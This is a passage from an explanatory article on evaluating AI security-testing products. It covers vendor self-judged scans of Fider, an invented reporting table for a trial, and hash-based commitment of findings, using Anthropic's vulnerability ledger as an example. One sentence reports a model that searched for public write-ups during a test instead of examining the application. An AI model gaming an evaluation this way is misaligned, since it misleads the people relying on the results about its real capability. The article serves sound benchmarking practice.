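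Even Doyensec couldn't see which models either product used. It also couldn't tell whether the inconsistent totals in XBOW's report on Fider came from a counting error or from someone adding findings by hand.

### When a vendor runs and judges its own test

A rival company, Hacktron, scanned the same version of Fider with its own product. A timestamp in the link to the scan dates it to 4 June, eight days after Doyensec's report. The scan took 27 minutes and cost $350. Hacktron's reviewer upheld 27 of the product's 31 findings, compared with 24 for XBOW and 17 for Aikido, but upheld only 22% of its severity ratings. The product rated 20 flaws high or critical, but the reviewer gave only six those ratings.

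Hacktron deserves credit for publishing the 22% and a link to the full scan. But its count of 27 is weaker evidence than Doyensec's counts, even if everyone at Hacktron acted honestly.

Hacktron knew the scores it had to beat, and its own reviewer decided which findings were true. If that reviewer had rejected four more findings, Hacktron would have finished behind XBOW. Two of the six most serious findings involved the same unprotected code, reached by different routes, so a judge who counted root causes might have merged them.

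Some of the answers were also public. Doyensec had hidden most details of unfixed flaws, but its report named a serious one that let an attacker take over accounts during sign-in. Hacktron's list includes the same flaw. Nothing suggests that Hacktron copied it, but a reader can't rule out that the report influenced the scan or the review. Such influence is plausible, since another vendor, Escape, describes in *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark* a model that looked for public write-ups during a test instead of examining the application.

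Finally, Hacktron was free to choose the target and to decide whether to publish. It scanned Fider but not Photoview, where it would have had to beat Aikido's 32 findings. Other vendors may have tried Fider, done badly and not published their results. To make a late entry more convincing, Hacktron could let an outside judge choose a new application, run all three products on it and review the findings without knowing which product each came from.

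### A one-page reporting table

The table below reports an invented result for the trial with 40 programmes.

| Item | Tern | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant | Company running an AI system | 20 people, 18 of them using AI |
| Versions | One model and one scaffold, unchanged all week | Nine models, listed by researcher |
| Human involvement | 16 hours a site, for restarts and checking | 40 hours a site |
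| Dates | 1–6 March, status fixed on 4 June | Same |
| Targets offered | 20 | 20 |
| Targets attempted | 20 | 19 (one person fell ill, and the site counts as zero) |
| Reports submitted | 60 | 33 |
| Valid findings | 36 | 24 |
| Of these, duplicates of flaws the owner knew about | 7 | 3 |
| Repeats of the entrant's own findings | 4 | 1 |
| Rejected | 14 | 6 |
| Pending | 6 | 2 |
| Precision, with the range if pending cases go either way | 67% (60–70%) | 77% (73–79%) |
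| Critical, high, medium, low | 3, 9, 18, 6 | 4, 8, 8, 4 |
| **Primary measure: valid findings of medium severity or higher** | **30** | **20** |
| Most of these on one site | 12 | 3 |
| Search costs | $48,000 for models, $32,000 for staff | $76,000 |
| Other costs | $30,000 for earlier engineering, $12,000 for triage | $6,600 for triage |
| All runs | 20 live, plus 12 on copies, which made 0, 2, 5; 1, 1, 2; 0, 0, 1; and 2, 3, 4 findings | 19 live |
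| Scope violations | 1, plus 3 that the gateway blocked | 0, plus 1 that the gateway blocked |

Below the table, the organiser should give the ratio of 1.5 with its interval, roughly 0.6 to 3.4. Tern made more findings, but the researchers had higher precision and found one more critical flaw, so each side could cite a result in its favour. Because the organiser chose the primary measure in advance, neither side can replace it with a more favourable one. The table also shows that 12 of Tern's 30 main findings came from a single site, which a press release would probably leave out.

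### Checking claims while the flaws are still secret

Readers can't check 30 findings without seeing the reports, but publishing the reports before the owners have fixed the flaws would help attackers. Tern can first publish a cryptographic hash of each report, which is a short string calculated from the report with a standard formula. Anyone with the report can recalculate the hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the report from the hash or write a different report with the same hash. If Tern publishes the hash in March and the report in June, readers can confirm that the report didn't change in between.

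Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries, each with a SHA-3-512 hash. Before Anthropic tells a project's maintainers about a flaw, the entry contains only the hash and a date. After reporting the flaw, Anthropic adds its status, severity ratings and date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw when the period for private repair ends.

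Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains what each hash covers, including the flaw's location, the code version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings at that time. To check an entry, a reader downloads the original record and recalculates its hash. The record contains a separate hash of the file that demonstrates the attack, so Anthropic can prove which file it had without publishing it. Bounty hunters could likewise hash screenshots of customers' data separately, since blacking out part of a report later would change its hash.

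A hash doesn't prove when someone wrote the report, however. Anthropic takes the dates in the ledger from its own records, and says they can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider has to save a copy of the hashes to establish that they existed by a certain date. A hash also doesn't show that a flaw is real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them directly, without review by an outside security firm.

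Public entries let outsiders notice problems. About three weeks after the ledger opened in May, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, pointed out that Anthropic had still not revealed ten findings that were past the policy's 90-day limit. The ledger also lacked CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and the only one that Anthropic's first announcement had identified by number, but it included the flaw by November. In the November update, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many entries repeated its own earlier findings. It marks such entries as duplicates but never removes their hashes.

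The ledger has no independent custodian, which a trial between competitors would need. Otherwise, an entrant could publish hashes of 500 guesses and later reveal only the 30 that turned out to be right. In the 40-programme trial, the procedure could work like this:

1. The entrant adds a long random string to each report, so that nobody can guess a short report and test the guess against its hash. It sends the report to a custodian with no stake in the result, such as a university.
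2. The custodian passes the report to the site's owner, and publishes the hash and the time of arrival the same day.
3. Entrants also send the custodian the logs of every run, including runs that found nothing, and the custodian publishes their hashes.
4. The custodian releases each report, including rejected ones, 30 days after the owner repairs the flaw. If the owner hasn't repaired it by the trial's final date, the custodian publishes only the verdict and severity, and keeps the rest sealed.

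The rule for releasing vulnerability details needs to be simple. Garrity found that Anthropic promised in one part of its policy to release details after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, but said in another part that it would generally wait 45 days after a patch. Repairing a website protects all its customers at once, while users of downloadable software also need time to install the update, so a trial that includes both should set a separate delay for each.

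### Three claims rewritten

Each claim on the left comes from a company's own website. The sentence on the right is what its evidence supports.

| Published claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| FireCompass: "our AI agents reached the world’s top three" | On 17 July 2026, FireCompass's agent, whose reports staff checked before submission, was third for the previous quarter on HackerOne's US board for businesses testing web applications. |
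| Frelas, for Aikido: "58% more coverage" | For $4,000 a scan, Aikido made 49 true findings and XBOW made 31 across two applications. XBOW found more in one and Aikido found more in the other. Nobody knows what share of the flaws either product found. |
| Hacktron: "found more real vulnerabilities than either $4,000 platform" | In one scan of Fider, run after Doyensec had published its results, Hacktron made 27 findings that its own reviewer considered true. Doyensec's reviewers had upheld 24 from XBOW and 17 from Aikido. |
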